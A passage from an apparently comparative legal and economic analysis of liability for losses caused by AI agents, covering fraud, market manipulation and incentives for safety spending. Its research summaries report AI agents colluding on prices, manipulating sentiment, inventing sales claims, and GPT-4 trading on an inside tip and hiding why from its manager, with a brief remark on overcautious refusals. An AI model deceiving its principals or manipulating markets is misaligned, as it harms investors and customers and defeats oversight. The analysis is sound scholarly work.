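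A generous rule may also require compensation for losses that benefited someone else. Parisi, Palmer and Bussani argue in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss* (2005), much as Bishop did, that tort law should compensate financial losses only to the extent that society as a whole is worse off. French courts measure what the claimant lost and don't deduct what its rivals gained, so the deployer in Case E could owe far more than society lost from its agent's false report.

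## Who is liable when an agent deceives or manipulates a market and no human meant it to

All four legal systems make a swindler pay for purely financial losses, even to strangers, because he meant to cause them. But nobody at the deployer or the developer meant to deceive the buyer in Case B or to distort the price at which the investor in Case C traded. To recover their losses, these victims must either persuade a court to accept some other state of mind in place of intent or bring a claim that doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind.

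### Recklessness and known tendencies

The English rule on deceit comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tram company's prospectus told investors that it could use steam power. This required official consent, which the directors assumed they would get but were mostly refused. A shareholder sued them and lost, because they had honestly believed what they wrote. The House of Lords held that recklessness can amount to deceit only if the speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true, so even gross carelessness isn't enough.

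American courts often apply a slightly wider test. A statement can also be fraudulent if the speaker knows he has less confidence in it, or less basis for it, than he implies. This could matter a great deal for software with a known error rate. Suppose a deployer checks its sales agent's conversations and finds that the agent invented one product claim in 50. At 10,000 claims a month, that is about 200 false claims. If the deployer left the agent running, it could argue under English law that it believed any particular claim was probably true. Under the American test, a buyer could answer that the agent presented every claim as certain and that the deployer knew this was unjustified.

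The known tendencies that Ramakrishnan uses to support a duty of care are less useful in a fraud claim. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. That disclosure doesn't mean the company would know about a lie to a particular buyer. A fraud claim would be stronger against a company that received specific complaints and did nothing.

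### What the programmer knew

Another approach is to look at the state of mind of whoever wrote the software, as the Singapore Court of Appeal did in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The case concerned 13 cryptocurrency trades that two computer systems made on 19 April 2017. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices, and the order book thinned out. The exchange's software then classified two customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought the currency they owed at whatever price was available.

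The only available price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so his software could keep running when the order book was nearly empty. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, about 250 times that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

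Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. The majority found that he wasn't, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. According to *algorithmic contracts*, a Singapore commentary, the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked whether a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have seen an obvious fundamental error.

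The case concerned mistake in contract, so it is only an analogy for fraud. It also fits AI agents poorly. The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so a judge could trace a price back to the person who chose it. Nobody chose the sales agent's false claims in that way. Its developer trained a model on enormous amounts of text, and its deployer told it to raise revenue.

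Another part of the ruling applies much better to AI agents. The Singapore Court of Appeal also counted what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was made. Someone who discovers the problem and leaves the software running to profit from it can't rely on his earlier innocence. If the deployer's sales manager had read the invented claims on Monday and left the agent alone until Friday, a buyer who paid on Thursday would have a strong case for fraud.

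### Whose mind counts as the company's

A company acts through many people, each of whom may know only some of the relevant facts. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent assured a buyer that a bungalow was good security for a mortgage. The agent didn't know the bungalow had serious structural problems, and the owner, who knew about them, was unaware of what the agent was saying. The English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the agent's statement with the owner's knowledge. Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly refused in 2016 to establish an immoral intention under § 826 of the Civil Code by combining facts that different people in a company knew separately.

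Some American judges are more willing to look at the company as a whole. In a 2008 securities case, *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs*, a federal appeals court imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Investors wouldn't need to name the guilty executive, because an announcement that important must have gone through someone who knew it was false. That inference is much weaker with an AI agent, which can send a customer an equally outrageous falsehood without anyone at the company reading it.

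Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest examining the system itself. They would treat an agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as a stand-in for care. A court would then trace these features to the people and companies that shaped them. The agent would remain property, and its features would only be evidence about the humans.

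Mukherjee and Chang's framework is a sensible way to organise the evidence. If the logs show that the agent tested several false claims and kept the one that sold best, and that the deployer had rewarded it on sales alone, a judge would learn a lot about what went wrong. But the reward shows only that the deployer wanted sales, as every business does. Using the agent's apparent purpose to show that the deployer was dishonest would change the law of fraud, although Mukherjee and Chang present their framework as strengthening existing doctrines.

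A legislature could drop the requirement to prove a state of mind. Stanciuc reports that Representative Trahan's draft bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If the final wording covered lost money, the buyer in Case B would not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind.

### The invented product facts in Case B

The deployer is bankrupt, so the buyer needs someone else to pay the 50,000. The obvious candidates are the deployer's managers and the developer.

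In England, a director who lies on his company's behalf is personally liable for deceit, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), and American law is similar. But no human at this company knew the agent was making things up, so its managers are not personally liable unless they ignored warnings. The developer is at even less risk, because it didn't make the claims or ask for them and probably never knew this buyer existed. The buyer's fraud claim against it should fail in both countries unless its staff knew the agent was cheating customers and helped it continue.

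German law looks more promising at first because accepting a foreseen loss counts as intent under § 826. In May 2020 the Federal Court of Justice applied § 826 to the diesel scandal and ordered Volkswagen to compensate a man who had bought a used car from an independent dealer, even though he had no contract with Volkswagen and his loss was purely financial. He couldn't know who in the company had approved the software that cheated emissions tests, so the court expected Volkswagen to explain its internal decisions. Volkswagen hadn't, so the court accepted his allegation that senior people knew.

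The buyer in Case B could ask for the same help with proof, but he would first need evidence suggesting that somebody senior had accepted the deception. Such evidence was easy to find in the Volkswagen case, because engineers had written software specifically to recognise an emissions test. When a sales agent improvises a false claim, there is no comparable sign that anyone decided to deceive. The developer can say that it tried to reduce such errors, and if that is true, it did not accept the loss in the sense that § 826 requires.

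In France the buyer may not need to prove intent, because carelessness is enough under Article 1240. He can argue that the developer released a sales agent without testing whether it told the truth, and claim his 50,000 if he proves that this caused his loss. He might also rely on a promise of accuracy in the developer's contract with the deployer, but any liability cap in that contract would then apply to him. Intent matters only if he sues the deployer's managers, because since 2003 the Cour de cassation has generally made managers personally liable to outsiders only for deliberate and particularly serious wrongdoing that is incompatible with their normal duties.

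### Two definitions of manipulation

In Case C, the agent did what traders call spoofing. Its legality when no human intended it depends heavily on whether the market is in the United States or Europe.

The main American statute on shares is the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 9 prohibits trading that moves a price if the trader's purpose is to get others to buy or sell. Section 10(b) bans manipulation and deception more broadly. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), investors had given money to the president of a small Chicago brokerage, who stole it. They sued the brokerage's auditors, who had failed to notice his rule that nobody else could open his mail. The U.S. Supreme Court held that section 10(b) requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, so carelessness isn't enough. It left open whether recklessness is enough, and the federal appeals courts have since accepted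 serious forms of it.

For futures and similar contracts, the Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the order is filled. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under that rule, used programs that earned him some $1.4 million over about ten weeks in 2011. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would work like a decoy. Case C has no such witness because the agent found the tactic itself.

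Even a programmer who writes the tool used for manipulation may escape liability. American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose firm had built software that a London trader used for spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further from the manipulation than Thakkar, who had written a feature to one trader's specification.

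Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation expressly covers orders and cancellations by trading algorithms. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. In *Winterflood Securities v Financial Services Authority* (2010), decided under earlier rules, the English Court of Appeal held that a firm could commit market abuse without meaning to mislead anyone.

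Case C fits this definition well, since other traders took the orders for real demand and the price moved. The deployer could still argue that honest traders also cancel orders when the market changes, and that an order the agent was ready to honour gave a true signal when it was placed. Whether the agent was ready is close to a question about its intention. A regulator would have to answer it by looking at how often the agent cancelled, how quickly, and whether it kept trading profitably in the opposite direction. If the agent placed 5,000 large orders and only three were filled, few judges would believe that the demand was real.

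### Fines for the regulator, damages for the investor

It is easier to fine the deployer than to get the investor's 30,000 back.

| | State of mind for a public penalty | The investor's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Intent or purpose under the specific manipulation rules; recklessness is often enough under the general anti-fraud rules | Yes, under both statutes, but the investor must prove the guilty state of mind |
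| England | None needed under the market abuse rules | None for market abuse as such; deceit requires dishonesty |
| Germany | Intent or gross carelessness | § 826, which requires intent |
| France | None needed for a regulator's fine | Article 1240, for which carelessness is enough |

American regulators can penalize some conduct without proving intent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can use parts of the Securities Act of 1933 against careless conduct and can punish brokers for poor controls. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The loss was unintended, but Knight later paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate safeguards. Private investors generally can't use these rules. They also can't sue someone who only helped with a securities fraud, because the Supreme Court ruled out such claims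 in 1994. That ruling protects a developer whose model ran inside somebody else's trading agent.

Public enforcement can still compensate investors. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million over years of spoofing by its traders, including roughly $312 million for victims. British law gives the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) a similar power. Tesco published a misleading profit update in August 2014, and the FCA later had it compensate people who had bought its shares before it corrected the figures. The FCA estimated the cost at around £85 million, plus interest. An English investor in Case C would have to hope for a similar scheme, because the High Court held in 2009 that shareholders couldn't sue Cable & Wireless directly for alleged market abuse.

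In December 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the most useful basis for a claim under German law. In a case involving IKB, a bank that had played down its exposure to American subprime mortgages, an investor argued that the ban on market manipulation was a protective statute under § 823(2). The court disagreed because the ban protected the working of the market as a whole, not individual investors.

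The EU regulation replaced that ban in July 2016, so the ruling doesn't strictly settle how a court should treat the new rules. Most German lawyers expect the same answer, since the regulation requires public penalties and gives investors no right to damages. Those who disagree argue that EU rules work properly only if victims can enforce them too. The diesel litigation is a good precedent for them. The German court long held that EU rules on approving new cars didn't protect individual buyers, but it reversed its position in 2023 after the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they did. Buyers can now recover part of the price even if the manufacturer was only careless.

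A similar ruling on market abuse would greatly improve the investor's position. Until the EU court makes one, the 2011 decision is the better guide, and an investor who can't prove intent will probably lose in Germany. In France, an investor can treat the deployer's breach of the EU regulation as a fault, and then has to prove only the loss it caused him.

### What one investor lost

Suppose the investor bought 100,000 shares at 10.30 while the agent's orders were in the market, and the price would have been 10.00 without them. His loss is 30,000. The 10.00 is hard to establish because it is hypothetical. An expert would have to reconstruct the order book without the agent's orders and estimate how everyone else would have traded. If good news about the company came out in the same minute, two competent experts could easily disagree about how much of the 0.30 the agent caused.

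Timing matters even more because spoofing usually moves a price only briefly. In *Gamma Traders v. Merrill Lynch Commodities* (2022), a futures trader sued over years of spoofing by Merrill's traders. Gamma had traded on many of the same days, but it didn't say at what times, or how long the distortions lasted. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the price could have recovered before Gamma traded.

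The investor's later decisions also affect whether he can prove a loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price doesn't by itself prove a loss, since the buyer owns shares he can sell at the same inflated price. The investor has a strong claim if he bought at 10.30 and the price fell back to 10.00 a minute later, but a weaker one if he kept the shares for a year and sold them at 12.

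French courts often treat misled investors as having lost only a chance to invest differently. If an investor overpaid by 30,000, and there was a 60 per cent chance that he would have waited for a better price had he not been misled, the award would be 18,000. He could argue that the overpayment is a more direct loss than a missed opportunity.

An AI agent leaves better evidence than a human trader calling out orders on a trading floor. Its logs should record each order to the fraction of a second, and the exchange keeps matching records. But the deployer and the exchange hold these records, and reconstructing the market for one investor could cost more than the 30,000 at stake.

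### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Simulations have shown that software can learn to harm other traders or customers without being instructed to. The best-known study of trading, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulated a market in which two algorithms were given an asset's true value and traded on it. Other simulated participants traded at random, bought more when the price fell, or set the price.

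If both algorithms trade heavily, the price quickly moves towards the true value and little profit is left. If both hold back, they earn more, but either could earn still more by trading heavily while the other holds back. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. They couldn't communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

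Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each setting. When there was little random trading, the algorithms' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, which put them only about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Each algorithm had learned to treat the last price as a sign of whether the other had restrained its trading. When the researchers artificially pushed the price far enough, both algorithms traded aggressively for about two rounds and then became less aggressive. Without access to the last price, they stopped colluding.

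When there was a lot of random trading in the market, the algorithms reached a similar result in a cruder way. Bold trades sometimes lost heavily through bad luck, and the algorithms rarely tried them again. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". A legal test based on purpose is particularly hard to apply here, because the algorithms weren't even responding to each other.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. He is largely right about existing law, and they also think such conduct falls outside current antitrust enforcement. Unlike the agent in Case C, these algorithms placed no fake orders. They traded less on what they knew, which is normally lawful, though other investors got worse prices as a result.

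The simulation is very different from a real exchange. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, although firms often train trading software in simulators, so this learning doesn't have to happen in a live market. Newer methods are also faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that the algorithms of two simulated shops could learn to keep prices high within 50,000 rounds. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the threat of retaliation made a one-off price cut unprofitable. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the concern that traders running the same model may all make the same error, whereas markets cope well with individual errors only if those errors are independent.

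### What language models do with a profit target

An agent built on a language model needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales, and kept notes for the next round. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two slightly different sets of instructions.

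Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, although a lawyer reviewing either set would have found nothing improper. Prices were higher when the instructions simply repeated the importance of profit than when they said that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, again in 21 runs, and it also priced above the competitive level. Its average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under full competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. It earned an average of 27.19 a round, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under a monopoly.

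The agents' written plans are the evidence most relevant to a court looking for purpose. The researchers found 239 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans that mentioned a price war, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers reset the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices, so the plans did influence its pricing. A claimant could use plans like these to explain an agent's behaviour, but they would show what its deployer wanted only if someone at the deployer had read them.

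Real markets have more than two sellers, and their customers change their habits, but the study is still good evidence that an ordinary instruction can produce the result. Companies can no longer easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, warned in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", according to Fish and colleagues.

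The simulation in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) comes closer to Case C. A trading agent could control posts written by the language model Llama 3.2, and a rival program traded on the sentiment of those posts. Using five days of detailed market data, the agent learned to post in ways that moved the price in its favour. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that this raised its profit by about 50 per cent. Nobody told the agent to mislead the other program, but the researchers had given it control of the posts and rewarded it for profit. A deployer that did the same with a real social media account would have trouble arguing that the manipulation was unforeseeable.

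The most famous experiment on market misconduct is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of trading on such tips. It traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and then usually hid the real reason from its manager. The experiment showed that a model could break a rule and lie about it without being told to. It gave no useful estimate of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had designed the pressure and the temptation.

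Researchers are now trying to find out what causes such lies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reconstructs the same scenario and varies what the agent stands to gain and whom it is answering. One part of the test covers 24 versions. If a false answer appears only when the agent would gain from lying, it looks much more like deceit than error. Case B may depend on that distinction.

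None of this shows how often agents manipulate real markets, and some results are reassuring. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents built on language models followed the crowd less than human subjects did. The same survey found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. An investor who suspects that several firms' agents moved a price together would therefore have to reconstruct what happened from each firm's private logs.

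## Whether liability makes developers spend more on safety

People who want wider liability usually want victims to be compensated, and they also expect developers to spend more on preventing harm if they have to pay for what their agents cause. Economists have a simple model of how liability affects spending on prevention, and researchers have looked for this effect among auditors, manufacturers and doctors.

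### What a developer gets back from being careful

The standard model owes much to the economist Steven Shavell. A developer chooses how much to spend on safety, *x*, so as to make this total as small as possible:

*x* + *s* · *p*(*x*) · *L*

*L* is the loss if the agent causes an accident, and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the developer's spending on safety, *x*, rises. *s* is the share of the loss that the developer expects to pay. If *s* is zero, the developer saves nothing on damages by being careful, although it may still be careful in order to keep its customers.

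Suppose extra testing costs 3 million and cuts the chance of a 1,000 million loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The average loss to society falls from 20 million to 10 million. But the developer gets only its share, *s*, of that saving, so it will pay for the testing only if *s* is above 30 per cent.

Several things can push *s* below that. Suppose strangers bear 600 million of the loss, all of it purely economic, and customers bear the other 400 million.

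| What reduces the developer's bill | Amount it still expects to pay | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 million | 100% |
| The economic loss rule bars the strangers' claims | 400 million | 40% |
| Contracts cap the customers' claims at half their losses | 200 million | 20% |
| Half of the remaining claims are never brought | 100 million | 10% |
| The developer has only 80 million | 80 million | 8% |

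This developer won't buy the testing. If a legislature let the strangers sue and changed nothing else, a developer with plenty of money would expect to pay 400 million, or 40 per cent of the total loss, and would buy the testing. A developer with only 80 million would still expect to pay 8 per cent and wouldn't buy it, because a wider duty of care can't make a company lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance could help, provided the insurer charges careful developers less.

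The model also assumes that the developer knows the risk. If the developer wrongly believes that testing would cut the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, it will expect to save only 1 million, and even full liability won't persuade it to test. Liability gives the developer a reason to find out the true figure, but it also makes the developer wary of creating evidence for a future claimant.

### When other companies gain

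If 800 million of the loss is business that the victims' rivals pick up, then on Bishop's argument society loses only the other 200 million. The testing costs 3 million and prevents an average of 2 million of real harm, so it wastes money, but a fully liable developer still buys it to avoid paying an average of 10 million in damages.

In this example an *s* of 20 per cent would give the right result. The economic loss rule won't reliably produce it, because the rule excludes clean-up costs as well as lost sales. Nobody gains from the 400,000 that the company in Case D spends on its servers, so by Bishop's own reasoning the right share there is 100 per cent.

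Competition can also distort the developer's costs. If the 3 million of testing delays the release and the developer loses 20 million of profit to competitors, testing costs it 23 million. Under full liability, testing saves it only 10 million in damages, so it releases the agent untested. The cost of testing to society is still close to 3 million, because the competitors gain most of what the developer loses. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites an argument by Baumann and Heine that punitive damages can offset this pressure to release too early. In this example, damages would have to exceed 2.3 times the loss for the developer to test.

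### Negligence and strict liability compared

Under strict liability, the testing cuts the developer's average bill from 20 million times *s* to 10 million times *s*. Negligence can give the developer a stronger incentive to test. A court would call it careless to skip a 3 million precaution that prevents 10 million of harm, but a developer that did the testing would owe nothing. Testing therefore cuts its average bill from 20 million times *s* to zero, and it buys the testing once *s* is above 15 per cent. A developer would need only 150 million in assets for liability to make the testing worth buying, compared with 300 million under strict liability.

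That advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Half of the accidents would have happened even with the testing. If a court awards only the share of losses that testing would have prevented, as in the lost-chance approach that Herbosch borrows from medical cases, the threshold goes back to 30 per cent.

Another advantage of strict liability is that it affects how widely a developer deploys an agent, as well as how carefully it builds one. Even after the testing, the agent causes an average loss of 10 million. If releasing it earns the developer 6 million and benefits nobody else, society is 4 million worse off. Under negligence, a careful developer releases it anyway because the victims bear the loss, but under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the loss and so doesn't release it. Strict liability would also prevent the release if users gained another 8 million that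 they didn't pay for, even though the release would then make society 4 million better off. This is Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability.

Herbosch argues that the law should encourage developers to keep improving agents that already outperform people. A court that asked only whether a booking agent matched a competent clerk would give the developer of a better agent no reason to improve it. Under strict liability, the developer would still save money whenever the agent avoided a mistake, if the law covered that kind of loss.

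Courts make mistakes under both rules. If a court overstates every loss by half, *s* rises to 150 per cent under strict liability and the developer spends somewhat too much. Uncertainty about the standard of care distorts spending more under negligence. For example, a developer that has done the worthwhile testing might consider a further 2 million audit, which would cut the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent and prevent an average of 1 million of harm. If a court would wrongly find the developer careless after an accident 30 per cent of the time without the audit and 10 per cent with it, the audit cuts the developer's average liability from 3 million to 0.9 million. The developer therefore buys the audit, even though it costs more than the harm it prevents.

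Liability can reduce care if the legal standard is too low. In *Auditor Reputation Concerns, Legal Liability, and Standards*, Rothenberg (2020) models an auditor who also cares about reputation, and finds that the auditor may make less effort under a lax standard than with no liability at all. Similarly, developers might spend less on safety if courts accepted a short safety checklist as proof that they had been careful.

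### When the deployer can prevent the loss too

Suppose the deployer can halve the remaining risk by adding a confirmation step that costs 1 million. It is best if both companies act, but if the developer has to pay for all the harm, the deployer has no reason to add the step.

Splitting the loss equally doesn't work either. Once the deployer has added the step, the developer's testing reduces the average loss from 10 million to 5 million. With half the liability, the developer would spend 3 million on testing to save itself 2.5 million. Testing saves the developer money only if it bears more than 60 per cent of the loss, and the deployer needs to bear more than 20 per cent for its step to be worthwhile. Assigning 70 per cent to the developer and 30 per cent to the deployer would produce both precautions, but a court would have to know a great deal about both companies to choose those figures.

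A negligence rule avoids some of this difficulty, because the court has to identify the right precautions but doesn't have to find the right split of the loss. If the deployer has added its step and the developer has skipped the testing, only the developer is careless, so it faces the whole average loss of 10 million.

In theory, the companies could also solve the problem with a contract in which the deployer pays the developer for better testing. Herbosch observes that experiments haven't adequately confirmed the theory behind such bargains, and that these bargains are harder to reach when neither side can predict how the AI will behave.

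### What the model implies for the four legal systems

The shares below are inferred from the legal rules and do not measure what developers expect to pay. They show how much a careless deployer might owe the victim directly, before accounting for problems with evidence, claims that are never brought, or insolvency. In Case A, the shop lost 60,000 in profit, and the transport was domestic and cost 5,000. In Case D, 150,000 of the 400,000 was spent on restoring deleted files.

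| | Case A: the late delivery | Case D: the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0% in most states; up to 100% in California or New Jersey | About 38% if deleted files count as damaged property; otherwise probably 0% |
| England | Usually 0% | About 38% if a court treats the disks as damaged; otherwise probably 0% |
| Germany | Up to 25% | About 38%, and possibly 100% |
| France | Up to 8% | 100% |

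Measured against the 30 per cent threshold, French law gives the strongest incentive to prevent break-ins, but its transport cap leaves very little incentive to prevent late deliveries. If a quarter of the victims never sue, the 38 per cent figure drops to 28 per cent and the precaution is no longer worth buying.

In England and the United States, a developer has weaker incentives than a deployer because it is harder to show that the developer owed the victim a duty. Developers also sell much the same model everywhere, so the rules in their largest markets matter far more than those in a smaller one, unless they can install a safeguard for that market alone. If 5 per cent of the losses fall in France, for example, full liability there gives a developer only 0.5 million a year to weigh against spending 3 million on testing.

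Shifting liability towards the developer in one small market could even increase use of a risky product there. Galasso and Luo describe work by Helland and colleagues on drug companies, which must make some decisions, such as pricing, uniformly across jurisdictions. If a small state moves liability from doctors to the manufacturer, its doctors face less liability for prescribing the drug, and the manufacturer can't raise the price in that state alone. An AI developer with one worldwide price might face the same problem if a small country moved liability from deployers to developers.

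### What auditors did when their liability changed

Auditors provide the closest evidence because their mistakes cost other people money but injure nobody. US states differ on which outsiders can sue a careless auditor. *Third-party auditor liability risk and trade credit policies* (Kyiu, Tawiah and colleagues, 2025) describes three standards. The narrowest lets people sue only if they have a contract with the auditor. The Restatement standard lets people sue if they belong to the group the auditor supplied the information for. The broadest covers anyone whose reliance the auditor could reasonably have foreseen.

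In the period that Kyiu and colleagues studied, 22 states moved to a more generous standard and two moved to a less generous one. Researchers can therefore use a difference-in-differences design, which compares companies in a state that changed its rule with companies elsewhere, before and after the change.

Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, studied going-concern warnings, in which an auditor states that a client may not survive. Auditors were more likely to issue these warnings to financially distressed clients in states where they faced more liability. States differ in many other ways that could explain this, so the researchers also looked at two sudden reductions in liability, in California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995. Warnings to distressed clients in those states became significantly less common afterwards,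 relative to warnings to similar clients elsewhere.

Insurers' estimates of the claims they would have to pay gave an earlier sign of the same effect. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (Gaver, Paterson and Pacini) examined 3,107 of these estimates from 1993 to 2004 and concluded that state liability standards affect how auditors behave.

This is good evidence that liability to strangers for lost money changes what professionals do. Whether it makes them more accurate is a separate question, because an auditor can protect itself by warning about almost everyone. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* sets out the auditor's choice in a formula. The auditor issues a warning when the client's chance of failing is above

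*F* / (*q* · *W* + *F*)

where *F* is the cost to the auditor of a false alarm, *W* is the wealth it would lose in a lawsuit over a failure it missed, and *q* is the chance of that lawsuit. If *F* is 1 million, *W* is 9 million and one missed failure in nine leads to a lawsuit, the auditor stays silent unless the client is more likely than not to fail. If every missed failure leads to a lawsuit, it issues a warning at a 10 per cent chance.

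The study then compared American regions by how likely a random panel of three federal appeal judges was to have a majority appointed by Democratic presidents, because such judges tend to be friendlier to investors. Where that likelihood was higher, auditors outside the four largest firms gave more warnings to distressed clients, and more of their warnings were false alarms. The largest firms' rate of false alarms didn't change, perhaps because they were always attractive targets for lawsuits. Federal securities claims require more than carelessness, so this is weaker evidence about negligence than the state studies are.

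A developer worried about lawsuits can make an AI agent overcautious, so that it asks for confirmation before every small step or refuses useful tasks. If users start approving requests without reading them, the developer has spent money and gained a defence in court without preventing much harm.

### Whether the accounts improved

A better test of care is whether companies later have to correct their published accounts (a "restatement"). Kyiu and colleagues cite research by Al-Hadi and others that found fewer restatements where auditors faced more liability to third parties. Kyiu and colleagues' own study found that suppliers gave more trade credit, or time to pay, to companies in states that raised this liability. Suppliers may have trusted the accounts more, but they may also have expected to recover money from the auditor if the customer went bankrupt, so the extra credit doesn't by itself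 prove that audits improved.

Mayberry, Park and Zhang (2024), in *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied a rule that resembles the division of liability between developers and deployers. The "audit interference rule" limits when an auditor can defend itself by blaming the client's own carelessness. Auditors bear a larger share of the liability if a state's courts adopt the rule, and clients bear a larger share if the courts reject it, but the total stays the same.

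*Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* examines a rule that moved liability towards auditors. Restatements became less common after courts rejected the rule and left clients with more of the liability. Clients also paid higher audit fees, which suggests that they bought more thorough audits. Adopting the rule made no significant difference, according to a 2025 summary of the paper by Temple University's Translational Research Center, which says the data covered 2000 to 2015.

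These results conflict less than they seem to, because letting more outsiders sue increases the total that careless companies must pay, while the interference rule only determines who pays it. For AI agents, the second finding suggests that liability on deployers could improve safety by making them demand better products and pay for them. But Mayberry and colleagues found larger improvements among bigger clients and those at higher risk of lawsuits. A small car-rental firm can't easily compare the safety of two models, and has little power to make a developer change either one.

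Liability can also move the problem elsewhere. Managers who want to report higher profits can adjust accounting estimates or change the business itself, for instance by cutting spending that would have paid off later. *Collateral Damage* (Jiu, Lin and colleagues) found that after courts expanded auditors' liability, auditors became stricter about estimates and clients relied more on changing the business. Many clients also moved to the four largest accounting firms. If only some of the harm that agents cause led to damages, developers would have a similar reason to concentrate on that harm, and smaller developers might lose customers to those that could afford the lawsuits.

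Overreaction can happen without a change in the law. Hall, Judd and Sunder (2016), in *Auditor Conservatism, Audit Quality, and Real Consequences for Clients*, studied auditors after one of their bank clients had failed. The auditors became more cautious with their other bank clients, which set aside more money for bad loans. These larger provisions were less accurate and no more timely, and the banks later reversed them. In the meantime, the banks were less able to lend. After a widely publicised break-in, a developer might likewise restrict agents that had nothing to do with it.

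Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, used federal fraud claims from 1996 to 2016 to study how changes in legal rules affect what auditors pay. A Supreme Court decision in 2011 made it harder to sue those who only help a company mislead investors, and auditors' exposure fell significantly in the regions the decision affected most. A 2007 decision about how much evidence of a guilty mind a claimant must allege at the start had a much less certain effect, possibly because judges didn't fully follow it. This is a reason to expect a new duty of care to have more effect than a reform that only changes what a claimant must allege.

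Auditors faced enough liability to take it seriously. Honigsberg and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that lawsuits cost audit firms about 15 per cent of their annual revenue. In 1990, lawsuits bankrupted the seventh-largest American audit firm.

### Suppliers that stopped selling

Companies can also respond to liability by withdrawing a product or not developing it. Early evidence was reassuring. As Galasso and Luo report, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also did more research and development. This may be partly because inventive companies make riskier products and need more insurance. In 2017 Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had made doctors want safer devices.

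Their study of implants found the opposite effect. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants and had far more money. Makers of silicone for breast implants also faced many lawsuits. Suppliers began refusing to sell materials for any permanent implant, including heart valves and others unrelated to the lawsuits.

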